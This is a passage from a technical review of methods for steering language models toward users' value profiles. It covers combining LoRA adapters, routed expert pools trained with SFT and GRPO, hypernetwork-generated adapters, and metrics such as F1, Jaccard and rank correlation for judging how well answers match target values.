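| Caring for people close to oneself | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
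| Concern for all people | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

People who put power first got less faithful answers, mainly because the base model started further from their views. With adapters and the prompt, their correlations rose by 0.56 and 0.61, compared with 0.44 for caring and 0.51 for concern for all people. Achievement started higher than power but gained only 0.39. "Hardest to steer" is therefore accurate for where these profiles end up, but not for how far steering moves the answers of people who value power on Qwen.

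Each row also describes a kind of person, not a single value. Power will often be irrelevant to the scenario facing someone who puts power first, and the system then selects other values, so a low figure in the power row doesn't directly measure the power adapter.

*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) offers some support for the conjecture that safety training causes the difficulty with self-enhancement. The experiment had a 13-billion-parameter model, built without moral guardrails, continue 1,000 dialogues. Naming a Schwartz value in the prompt raised the average score for expressing that value from 0.57 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-enhancement values, achievement and power, reached 0.93 and 0.87, while benevolence reached 0.80, so self-enhancement was no harder than benevolence in this model. But the model, task and scoring all differ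 from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, and the classifier that produced the scores was only moderately accurate, especially for power. A better test would train the same adapters on one model before and after its safety training.

### Intrinsic and prompted value expression

An adapter and a prompt may add to each other because they work partly through different mechanisms. The evidence comes from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes intrinsic expression, which comes from training, from prompted expression, which follows an instruction. The researchers ran 26,334 real user questions through language models, with and without a prompt that assigns a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in average activations between the two groups gave one steering direction for intrinsic expression and one for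 prompted expression.

The intrinsic and prompted directions overlap. The part they share roughly matches the structure of Schwartz's circle, well for the four higher-order groups and less well for the ten single values. Han and colleagues removed the part of each direction that points along the other, then steered Qwen2.5-7B with what was left. On a six-point questionnaire in five languages, the effect fell from 1.74 points to 0.47 for the intrinsic direction and from 2.21 to 1.62 for the prompted one. In free-form answers, however, both directions lost about half of their effect.

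The leftover prompted part strengthens instruction following in general, including in translation tasks unrelated to values. The leftover intrinsic part favours a wider vocabulary. When Han and colleagues steered toward achievement, the intrinsic direction often produced the words "work" and "project", while the prompted direction often produced "achievement" and "goals".

DPO is a form of preference training, so an adapter trained with it may mainly strengthen intrinsic expression, while the prompt adds expression that comes from following instructions. If these mechanisms overlap, using both should have a larger effect than either alone, but a smaller one than the two effects added together. The Llama results fit this pattern. The prompt raised the correlation by 0.241 over the base model, the adapters raised it by 0.246, and both together raised it by 0.391. Correlations do not add exactly,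 so this is only a rough indication.

This explanation is an inference, because Han and colleagues studied activations and individual neurons, not adapters. The combined gain may also have simpler causes. The prompt names low-priority values, and the two loaded adapters carry no information about which of those values matter in the question. Using both methods may also just push the model harder in the same direction, in which case a larger multiplier on the adapters could produce as large a gain. Researchers could compare how an adapter changes activations with the intrinsic and prompted directions, and test the adapters at several strengths.

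### Adding and averaging adapters

Let A₁ and B₁ be the thin matrices of one adapter, and A₂ and B₂ those of another. Combining them means adding their corrections to the same weight matrix W:

h = Wx + (α/r)(w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the strength of each adapter. If both are 1, the result is a sum, and if both are ½, it is an average. The combined correction can have rank up to 32 when each adapter has rank 16. An operator can store it exactly as one larger adapter by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ above A₂, with each weight multiplied into its adapter's B or A.

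It is tempting to keep the original size by averaging the As and the Bs separately, but this gives a different result:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The average of the products is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the factors separately halves the weight of both trained corrections and adds two mixed terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which were never trained. The two results differ by ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂), so they agree only when this product is zero, such as when both adapters share the same A.

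A rank-1 example shows the effect. Suppose A₁ = (1, 0) and B₁ is the column (1, 0), so the first adapter passes on the first input number and drops the second. Suppose A₂ = (0, 1) and B₂ is the column (0, 1), so the second adapter does the reverse.

| Method | First row of the correction | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the products | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Product of the averages | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

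For the input (1, 0), averaging the products gives (0.5, 0), which is half of what the first adapter would add. Averaging the factors gives (0.25, 0.25), which changes the second coordinate even though neither adapter would change it for this input.

The problem can be worse, because many different pairs of A and B give the same product BA. For example, changing the sign of every number in both A and B leaves BA unchanged. If two adapters differ only in this way, averaging their products returns the original adapter, but averaging their factors returns zero. For this reason, *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measures an adapter's size on the product. Developers should check which operation their software performs when it combines adapters.

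### Interference between adapters

Two adapters may not work well together even when the system adds them correctly. Each was trained alone, on activations from the base model, so when both are active, the later layers receive activations that neither adapter was trained on. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that opposing values may partly cancel or interact in unintended ways when added. They suggest adjusting the weight of each value to the scenario, but have not tried it.

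Combining models trained separately for different objectives is an older idea than value adapters. Xu and colleagues trace it to two methods from 2023, the rewarded soups of Ramé and colleagues and the personalized soups of Jang and colleagues. Both methods train one model for each objective, then take a weighted average of the models' parameters. Changing the averaging coefficients changes the balance between objectives without new training.

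Xu and colleagues' own test, published in 2026, is closer to the present problem because they merged DPO adapters for separate values, though the values were helpfulness, harmlessness and safety rather than Schwartz's. On Llama-2-7B they found that training for harmlessness alone made the model considerably less helpful, and that averaging separately trained adapters only partly solved this. They changed the method by training the adapters one after another, with a penalty on statistical dependence between each new adapter and the earlier ones. They also let each adapter's weight in the merge vary between 0 and 1, without requiring the weights to add up to 1, and used validation data to pick the best combinations.

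| Version | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dependence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both changes | 1.66 | 0.61 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The scores come from small reward models and have no natural unit, but GPT-4 also preferred the resulting answers in most comparisons with other methods. The result may not carry over fully to a request for both power and benevolence. Developers want every answer to be helpful and harmless, but according to Schwartz's theory, an answer that expresses more power should express less benevolence. The method also makes the adapters somewhat less independent, because each new one has to be trained against all the earlier ones, which would mean eighteen others for the nineteenth adapter.

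Most other evidence on interference concerns skills such as mathematics and code. Aharon and colleagues merged four public Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adapters trained for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Adding them at full strength reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Halving the strength of every adapter raised the scores to 70.5% and 56.1%.

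Halving is a sensible first attempt for value adapters too, but this experiment shows only that it limits damage. None of the four adapters improved GSM8K scores when used alone, so that test could not show whether halving preserves a benefit. Half-strength value adapters will probably also express their values less strongly, so a developer has to measure both the damage and the strength of expression to choose the weights. The adapters' sizes also matter, because the mathematics adapter was about ten times as large as each of the other three and dominated the sum even with equal weights.

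Some apparent interference comes from faulty adapters. One adapter listed by its publisher for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3. In a controlled comparison, including it increased the drop in GSM8K score from 9.2 to 21.7 percentage points. Another adapter's correction was so small that it had no effect. Aharon and colleagues therefore check that each adapter was trained on the exact model in use and that its correction is not close to zero. Changing the base model, even to a minor new version, thus requires retraining every value adapter.

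Merged adapters may also fail to combine what each has learned. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where those spouses live. When they asked where a person's spouse lives, which requires both facts, accuracy with the two adapters stayed below 10%. Good results required a further adapter trained on the combined question. Expressing two values may be easier than chaining two facts, since an answer can mention both values. But weighing one value against the other is more like chaining facts, and the training data for single-value adapters contains no examples of answers that balance two values.

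Forcing adapters apart after training may not help. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the outputs of image-generation adapters strictly orthogonal, so that they could not overlap directly. The merged images did not separate the two concepts any better, and people preferred the images from plain addition in 81.3% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues had more success, possibly because they imposed their penalty during training, when the adapters could still adjust to it.

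Training a single adapter on all the data together can avoid the need for merging. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B with adapters that judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as factual correctness. An adapter trained jointly on single answers and pairs of answers averaged 90.4 on a 100-point accuracy measure. The best mixture of two separately trained adapters averaged 86.6, less than the 87.9 of an adapter trained on single answers alone. Merging moves every weight by the same fraction from one adapter toward the other, whereas joint training can favour whichever task depends more on a particular direction. Zangooei and colleagues note that earlier work found merging better when the two datasets were unrelated. The scenarios for different values overlap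 heavily, so joint training is worth trying for value adapters too.

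## Training a pool of adapters that takes the whole profile as input

Wang and colleagues' V-RoLoRA trains a pool of LoRA adapters together and mixes them in proportions that depend on the target vector. They call each adapter an expert, after the older mixture-of-experts design that the method follows. Training determines what each expert contributes, and none is assigned to a particular value. A request for security alone and one for security and universalism may use the same experts in different proportions.

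Each training example that carries two or three values trains the pool's mixture for that combination directly, whereas separately trained adapters are first combined when a user asks for two values. ValueEval suits this method because most of its training arguments share a few dozen conclusions, with about 100 arguments per conclusion. The model therefore trains on many different answers to the same prompt, and apart from the stance, the target vector is the main information it has about which answer is wanted.

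### From target vector to adapter

The system converts a request into a correction to the model's weights in five steps:

1. The request arrives as a row v of K ones and zeros, where K is 10 for the Schwartz values and 6 for the moral foundations.
2. The system multiplies v by E, a matrix of random numbers that stays frozen after its creation. This turns the digits into a list of features.
3. The router, a small trainable layer with weights W_g and constants b, turns the features into one number per expert, called a logit: z = W_g E v + b.
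4. The softmax function turns the logits into mixing weights: g_m = e^(z_m) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_M)), where M is the number of experts.
5. The system adds the weighted corrections of all the experts to each adapted layer: h = Wx + (α/r)(g_1 B_1 A_1 x + … + g_M B_M A_M x).

Suppose a pool has three experts, and a request for security gives them logits of 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, and they sum to 4.086. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first expert contributes about two-thirds of its full correction and the third contributes less than a tenth.

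Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so the total weight is the same whether the user asks for one value or five. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, by contrast, adds two adapters at full strength. Softmax weighting also cannot subtract an expert or switch them all off. If v contains only zeros, the constants b still produce a mixture, so a user who requests no values does not get the base model back.

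The mixture is the same for every token of the answer and in every layer, whereas many mixture-of-experts models choose experts afresh for each token. Wang and colleagues fix the mixture to keep the answer's values consistent, and this also lets an operator merge the correction into W once for each profile. But the question does not affect the mixture. A profile that includes tradition produces the same weights for a question about a summer festival as for one about tax forms, so somebody has to select the relevant values beforehand.

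### What the router can learn about combinations

Wang and colleagues point out that E and W_g act together as one matrix with a column for each value. Each requested value therefore adds its own fixed numbers to the logits, whatever else the user requests. Suppose stimulation and security have opposite effects, and b is zero.

| Request | Logits | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
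| Stimulation | −1, 0, 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Both | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The middle expert gets more weight when the user asks for both values than when the user asks for either one alone. Larger numbers make the effect much stronger. If security adds 3, 1 and −5, and stimulation adds −5, 1 and 3, the middle expert gets a weight of 0.12 for each value alone and 0.96 for the two together. A router this simple can reserve an expert for answers that balance two values, which adding separate adapters cannot do. But there are 45 pairs of Schwartz values, so a pool of eight experts is too small to have one for each pair.

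The purpose of the random matrix E is less obvious. Wang and colleagues expect a trainable E to drift and let the values interfere with one another, and their frozen version did score higher in three of four comparisons. But they did not test the simplest option, giving the digits straight to the router. That would keep the values completely separate, whereas the random columns of E overlap slightly. If E has 64 rows, the width that Wang and colleagues give for the embeddings in several comparison methods, two columns typically have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1 or −0.1. An update for security would then slightly change the logits for tradition too.

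A pool may also end up using only a few of its experts. An expert's weight scales its gradient as well as its output, so in the three-expert example the first expert's gradient is about seven times as large as the third's, other things being equal. The first expert can then improve faster and receive still more weight. *Balancing the Experts* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this routing collapse, along with underused experts, as a critical problem when developers train LoRA pools with GRPO. Wang and colleagues' training objective has no term to prevent it. Developers can check for collapse by averaging each expert's weight over all the target vectors in the training data.

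### The first stage: supervised fine-tuning

Training starts with SFT on the labelled answers. For each example, the router computes the mixture from the target vector, and training raises the probability of the reference answer under that mixture. Only W_g, b and the experts change.

Wang and colleagues blame this stage for answers like the first one on student loans, which take a suitable stance but give a reason that does not fit the value. The SFT loss probably encourages this. It counts every word of the reference answer equally, and many of those words belong to a stock opening such as "I would say", state the stance, or restate the topic. A model can predict most of them without using the target vector. SFT also scores only the reference answers, so it does not penalize poor reasons the model would write by itself.

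The SFT stage is still useful as preparation, because reinforcement learning can only favour answers that express the requested values if the model sometimes writes them. Wang and colleagues call SFT a cold start for this reason.

### The second stage: GRPO

GRPO trains the same experts and router on answers that the model writes itself. Each round has four steps.

First, the model writes eight answers to one prompt x with one target v. It samples them at random, so they differ.

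Next, the value classifier estimates the probability that each value is present in each answer y. It then produces its own row of ones and zeros, v̂, with a one for every value whose probability is at least 0.5.

The system then scores each answer:

C = (number of digits on which v and v̂ agree) / K

reward = λ₁C + λ₂O

C measures the match with the target. O covers other requirements, such as keeping to the expected format, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Without the format reward, the model tended to produce disfluent answers.

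Finally, the system compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training minimises

L = −E[ (1/8) Σ Âᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, v) ]

where π(yᵢ | x, v) is the probability of answer i, Σ adds up the eight answers, and E averages over prompts. Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

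The table shows an invented group of eight answers, with security and universalism as the target. Here λ₁ is 1, and all eight answers earn the same format reward, so it cancels out. The mean match is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.12.

| Values the classifier finds | Match C | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Security, universalism | 1.0 | 1.88 |
| Security | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| Security, conformity | 0.8 | 0.21 |
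| None | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Security, conformity, tradition | 0.7 | −0.63 |
| Universalism, achievement, self-direction | 0.7 | −0.63 |
| Achievement | 0.7 | −0.63 |
| Achievement, power | 0.6 | −1.46 |

Training most strongly reinforces the answer that expresses both values, as it should. But it also slightly reinforces the answer that expresses no values, and makes an answer that expresses universalism less probable.

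Wang and colleagues use a batch size of 1 and at most 1,000 steps in this stage. If each step covers one prompt, the model trains on at most 1,000 prompts and writes at most 8,000 answers. They also set the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model to zero. DPO includes such a restraint through β. Here, the format reward, a limit on the size of updates and the short training have to keep the model from drifting into strange answers that happen to score well with the classifier.

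### The reward for expressing no values

An answer that expresses no values scores well because most of the target's digits are zeros. If the target has two active values out of ten, such an answer agrees with it on the other eight and scores 0.8. With three active values the score would be 0.7, and with one active moral foundation out of six it would be 0.83. Most of the targets Wang and colleagues use have about this many active values. They do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula.

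They name two possible replacements for C, Jaccard similarity and F1. Jaccard similarity is the number of values in both the target and the answer, divided by the number in at least one of them. F1 is twice the number of shared values, divided by the sum of the number in the target and the number in the answer. Neither gives credit for correctly leaving a value out.

| Values in the answer, with two requested | Share of matching digits | Jaccard | F1 |
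|---|---|---|---|
| Both requested values | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One requested value | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One requested and one other value | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| One other value | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a high score is not harmful in itself. If seven answers express nothing and the eighth expresses both requested values, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. Jaccard and F1 give the same advantages for this group because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale.

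The choice between matching digits and Jaccard matters in groups with a wider mix of answers. In the earlier group of eight, Jaccard would change the advantage of the answer without values from 0.21 to −0.92. The choice also matters when seven answers express no values and the eighth expresses one wrong value. Matching digits gives the seven a positive advantage, so training pushes the model toward expressing no values. Jaccard gives all eight a score of 0, so the group has no effect on training.

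The scores also differ in how much risk they reward. Suppose an answer expresses no values, and the model could add a sentence that the classifier will read as expressing either a requested value or an unrequested one. With matching digits, adding the sentence raises the expected score only if the chance of a requested value is above one half. With Jaccard or F1, any nonzero chance raises it. If the answer already expresses one of two requested values, the chance must exceed one quarter under Jaccard.

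Jaccard and F1 also have weaknesses. They score an answer that expresses all ten values higher than one that expresses none, and if an answer expresses none of the requested values, they score it the same whether it expresses one wrong value or several. They are also undefined when neither the target nor the answer has an active value, which can happen because a target with no active foundations is among the 20 most frequent in the Moral Integrity Corpus. A developer could instead average the share of requested values that are present and the share of unrequested values that are absent. Expressing nothing and expressing everything would then both score 0.5, while expressing one of two requested values and nothing else would score 0.75.

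Wang and colleagues found that, in answers generated after training, the classifier tended to detect common combinations of few values. They attribute this to the uneven data used to train the classifier. A reward that favours leaving values out would also encourage such combinations, and retraining with Jaccard as the reward would help show how much the reward contributes.

### Starting from separate experts

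All the values in V-RoLoRA share one set of experts, so training for one value can undo progress on another. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) regard this as the main problem with joint training. For each of four qualities of a good answer (honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction-following), they estimated the direction in which preference training would first move the base model's weights. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, so they agreed moderately overall, but they disagreed in sign on about 71% of the individual weights examined. If disagreement means that the four signs were not all the same, this is less than the 87.5% expected from four random directions.

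They train a separate LoRA expert for each of the four qualities, merge the experts into one adapter, and then briefly train that adapter on all the qualities together. On Llama-3.1-8B, the base model averaged 34.2 over five benchmarks. Ordinary DPO on all the data raised the average to 42.9. A plain average of the four experts reached 44.5 with only three-quarters as much training, and the full method reached 46.2. Kim and Lee found that most of the recovery after merging came from ordinary DPO.

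Zangooei and colleagues found the opposite for adapters that judge answers, where joint training did better than merging. Kim and Lee's training method is closer to value steering, but they combine honesty and helpfulness, which every user wants together, and their finished adapter does not accept a target vector. Their result does suggest a middle course, in which a developer trains a separate adapter for each value and then uses these adapters as the starting experts of a routed pool. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a related design, which extracts experts from existing single-objective models and mixes them according to a user's preferences.

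### Generating an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Instead of mixing a fixed pool, it can write a new LoRA adapter for each profile. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, built one called Profile-to-PEFT for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It works as follows:

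1. The base model summarises a user's past activity, and a search tool adds the past items most relevant to the current request.
2. A frozen text encoder turns this profile into one vector.
3. The system attaches a learned code for a particular weight matrix and layer.
4. The hypernetwork outputs the numbers of A and B for that position.

The system repeats the last two steps for every position that receives an adapter. During training, it loads the generated adapter into the base model and measures how well the model predicts what the user wrote next. It then uses the prediction error to update the hypernetwork, while the base model stays frozen.

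Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 20.44 seconds to train one by the older method. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours, and Tan and colleagues calculate that it saves time overall after 1,450 users. This assumes that the alternative is training one adapter per user. With one adapter per value, training time does not depend on the number of users, so a hypernetwork for value profiles would not save time in this way.

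Tan and colleagues' tasks included tagging films, predicting product ratings, and writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets in a user's style, but none tested values. The profiles closest to value profiles described demographic details and personality traits, and came from two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of empathetic essays. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the results suited each person. On the Reddit posts, the average rose from 1.71 for the base model to 2.21, which is still low.

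It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the individual's profile. On users unlike those in training, accuracy in the classification tasks was 0.532 for the base model and 0.581 with generated adapters. When the hypernetwork received a random user's profile, accuracy was 0.570, so much of the gain may have come from training on the tasks in general. Shuffling the profile lowered accuracy to 0.535, which suggests that the profile mattered more. A test with values should include the same control, using an adapter generated from another person's values.

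Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, designed a version small enough to run on a phone. The phone's own language model turns eight examples of the user's writing into a vector. Small networks then reduce the vector to 16 numbers for each A or B and use these to mix 16 learned matrices. V-RoLoRA mixes complete BA corrections, but the phone version mixes the As and Bs separately, so its corrections contain cross terms like those that arise from averaging the factors of finished adapters. Here, the cross terms are present during training, so the system can learn to use them.

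This version was not tested on values either. Its tasks were writing product reviews, Reddit posts and titles for scholarly articles, and the score measured word overlap with what the person had written. In one test on product reviews with a 1-billion-parameter model, a single shared adapter scored 33.06 and the generated adapters scored 34.08, improving the score for 77% of users. When each user received an adapter based on somebody else's writing, the score fell to 31.93, below the shared adapter's. This is better evidence that a hypernetwork can use individual information, although that information was mostly style and interests.

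Augenstein and colleagues warn that their method will work poorly for "iconoclastic" users, who don't resemble the training population. Someone who ranks both power and universalism very highly could be such a user. Tan and colleagues found that adding more kinds of users to the training data improved results, while adding more users of the same kinds did little. A developer generating adapters for value profiles should therefore prioritize the variety of profiles over their number.

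In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) come closest to testing a binary target vector. Their hypernetwork takes a set of safety policies, on subjects such as privacy and misinformation, and an operator can switch each one on or off. They trained it with all policies on, all but one on, only one on, and none on. They then switched off two at once, which the training data did not include, and counted how often the model still reasoned explicitly about each policy.

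On a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the misinformation and privacy policies reduced reasoning about them by 77% and 52%, and reasoning about sexual content barely changed. Switching off privacy and sexual content reduced reasoning about them by 54% and 31%, but reasoning about misinformation, which should not have changed, rose by 34%. Across two model sizes and three pairs of policies, the generated adapters reduced the targeted reasoning more than editing the prompt did in ten of twelve comparisons. The method can therefore handle some new combinations, but with side effects. Safety policies rarely oppose one another, so a pair of values such as stimulation and tradition would be a harder test.

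*Zhyper* (2025) comes closer to the subject of values, because it generates adapters from descriptions of cultures. It tests them on CulturalBench, a benchmark that covers many countries and regions. But a model can answer questions about a culture correctly without arguing from that culture's values.

### Choosing a design

None of these papers compares separate adapters, a routed pool and a hypernetwork on the same values, data and base model, so the choice among them has to rest mainly on practical differences.

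Storage seldom determines which design to choose. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's nineteen adapters take up about half a gigabyte. A pool of eight rank-8 experts on all the linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 168 million parameters and take up about a third of a gigabyte, however many values it covers. In both designs, the system stores only a short row of numbers for each user. A hypernetwork can be smaller, with 14 million extra parameters in one of Augenstein and colleagues' versions. But Tan and colleagues also need a text encoder with 4 billion parameters, which takes up more space than smaller adapters could save. Storage becomes a serious problem only if the operator keeps a trained adapter for every user, since a million adapters of 27 megabytes each would take up 27 terabytes. *vSFT* (2026) points out that with a hypernetwork, the operator can store and edit profiles as text and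 generate adapters only when needed.

The number of values affects training more than storage. Separate adapters need one training run and one set of answer pairs for each value, so going from ten values to nineteen nearly doubles the work. In a pool, nine more values add only nine columns to E. But the number of combinations grows about five-hundredfold, so the labelled examples cover a much smaller share of them. A hypernetwork that takes text as input has no fixed list of values, but it still needs training profiles that mention the values.

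Adding a value later is easiest with separate adapters, because the existing ones do not change. In a V-RoLoRA pool, the developer has to retrain the classifier to recognise the new value. The developer also has to label the old examples for it, because the training treats a missing value as one to avoid. The joint training then alters experts that every other profile uses, so the developer has to retest the old profiles. With a hypernetwork, describing the new value in the profile may be enough, but nobody in these studies tried this with human values.

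All three designs will produce some adapter for a combination that was missing from the training data. Separate adapters are not trained on any combination, so performance depends on how well their corrections work when added together. A pool is trained on the common combinations and can apply what it learned about each value to a new combination. That advantage is uncertain, because steering by prompt did better than the pool in Wang and colleagues' test on unseen combinations.

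Separate adapters are the safer first choice when the list of values may change, when the examples are pairs of answers about single values, or when most requests concern one or two values. They also make faults easier to trace, because a developer can remove the adapter for one value, such as power, and see what changes. A routed pool is worth the extra work when the list is settled, many examples carry several labels, and the classifier is accurate enough to serve as a reward. A hypernetwork suits free-text profiles that differ greatly from person to person. It needs a wide range of such profiles for training and, before use, a test on held-out people to confirm that the generated adapters change the values in the answers as well as the style.

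## Measuring how well an answer matches several target values

Comparing these designs requires a measure of controllability, which is how closely the values in a model's answers match the target vector. A judge reads each answer and reports which values it expresses, and a formula compares that report with the target. The judge may be a person, a small trained classifier or a large language model with instructions. The result can mislead if the formula hides important failures or the judge reports values that the answer does not express.

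### Targets of ones and zeros

Suppose the target is security and universalism, and the judge finds security and benevolence in the answer. Security is a true positive (TP), benevolence is a false positive (FP) because nobody requested it, and universalism is a false negative (FN) because it is missing. Three common scores follow from these counts:

- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2/4 = 0.5
- Jaccard similarity = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 1/3 = 0.33
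- Label accuracy = the share of the ten digits that agree = 8/10 = 0.8

Label accuracy, which V-RoLoRA uses in its reward, is much higher because it also counts the seven values absent from both lists. For a single answer, F1 and Jaccard always agree on which of two answers is better. They can disagree over a whole test set, because researchers average them differently. Wang and colleagues report three averages:

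- Micro-F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all answers and values, then computes one F1 from the totals.
- Macro-F1 computes a separate F1 for each value over all answers, then averages these.
- Mean Jaccard computes the similarity for each answer, then averages over answers.

The table shows an invented test set of six answers.

| Answer | Target | Values the judge finds | Jaccard |
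|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security, universalism | Security, benevolence | 0.33 |
| 2 | Security, universalism | Security, universalism | 1 |
| 3 | Security, benevolence | Security, benevolence | 1 |
| 4 | Universalism, benevolence | Universalism, benevolence | 1 |
| 5 | Security | Security | 1 |
| 6 | Security, stimulation | Security | 0.5 |

The first five answers contain eight true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so micro-F1 is 16/18, or 0.89. The F1 scores are 1 for security and 0.8 for both universalism and benevolence, which average 0.87. A user asks for stimulation, a rare value, only in the sixth case, and the model's answer doesn't express it.

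| Answers included | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| All six | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Missing stimulation hardly changes micro-F1, because it is one of eleven requested values, but it sharply lowers macro-F1, because its F1 of 0 counts as much as the F1 for security. If the set contained a hundred copies of each of the first five answers, the one miss would leave micro-F1 at 0.89 but still reduce macro-F1 to 0.65.

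Macro-F1 also depends on how undefined scores are handled. The other six Schwartz values appear in neither the targets nor the answers, so their F1 is zero divided by zero. The figures above leave them out. Counting each as 0 would give a macro-F1 of 0.26, and counting each as 1 would give 0.86, so a report should state which rule it uses.

A model can get a fairly high micro-F1 even if its answers don't depend on the target values. If all six answers expressed security and universalism, the two values that users request most often here, micro-F1 would be 0.70 and mean Jaccard 0.58, though macro-F1 would be only 0.39. A useful check is to shuffle the targets and score each answer against a request meant for another, which shows how much of the score does not come from steering.

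For Llama-3.1-8B on ValueEval, Wang and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.504 without GRPO and 0.529 with it, but macro-F1 falls from 0.439 to 0.334. Someone who saw only micro-F1 would conclude that GRPO improved control, when it probably made control of some values worse. The size of GRPO's own effect is uncertain because the figures without it are identical to those for MOELoRA, an existing method in the same comparison, and the two designs may differ in other ways.

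Wang and colleagues use grids to show which combinations fail, because neither F1 average does. Each grid has a row for each of the 20 most common target combinations and a column for each combination that the classifier finds. With good control, most answers would lie on the diagonal. Instead, answers for many different targets fall into the same few columns, which are the common combinations mentioned earlier. A model that ignored its target would fill the same columns in every row.

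### Graded profiles

Graded targets need other measures. The festival organiser in the earlier example rated preservation of nature 5, stimulation 4 and conformity 2, and these are the three values relevant to the decision. Suppose a rater scores three possible answers on the same scale from 1 to 6. Five measures can compare each answer's scores a with the target t:

- Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) compares only the order of the values. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values.
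- Jensen-Shannon divergence first turns each list of scores into shares that add up to 1. With p and q as the two sets of shares and m as their average, it equals ½Σ p log(p/m) + ½Σ q log(q/m). Identical shares give 0.
- Top-k overlap is the Jaccard similarity between the k highest values in each list.
- Cosine similarity is Σta / (√Σt² × √Σa²), which compares the directions of the two lists as vectors.
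- L2 distance is √Σ(t − a)², the ordinary straight-line distance between them.

| Measure | Weak answer: 3, 2, 1 | Swapped answer: 4, 5, 2 | Exaggerated answer: 6, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.931 |
| L2 distance | 3.00 | 1.41 | 2.45 |

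The swapped answer puts nature and stimulation in the wrong order of priority, yet it is the closest by L2 distance. The weak answer has the right priorities but hardly expresses them, and it is the best or joint best by every measure except L2. A developer must therefore decide which kind of error matters more before choosing a measure.

Rank correlation does not reflect overall strength or the size of the gaps between values. It is also coarse when few values are relevant. With three values and no ties, it can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. It is undefined if the rater gives every relevant value the same score.

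Jensen-Shannon divergence reflects the gaps between scores but not their overall strength, because dividing by the total removes it. The method of converting scores into shares also matters, because centred profiles like those of Poole and Jahanbakhsh contain negative numbers and a share cannot be negative. Top-k overlap does not measure the order within the top k or anything below it.

Cosine similarity also ignores overall strength, as does the reward in Chen and colleagues' rewriting system. Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high when all the scores are positive. An answer that reversed the organiser's ranking, with scores of 2, 4 and 5, would have a cosine similarity of 0.80 and a rank correlation of −1. Subtracting each list's mean first avoids most of this problem. L2 distance includes strength, but it doesn't separate errors in strength from errors in priority. It also assumes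 that the two scales mean the same thing, but a person who rates nature 5 out of 6 may not want advice that a rater would score 5 for nature.

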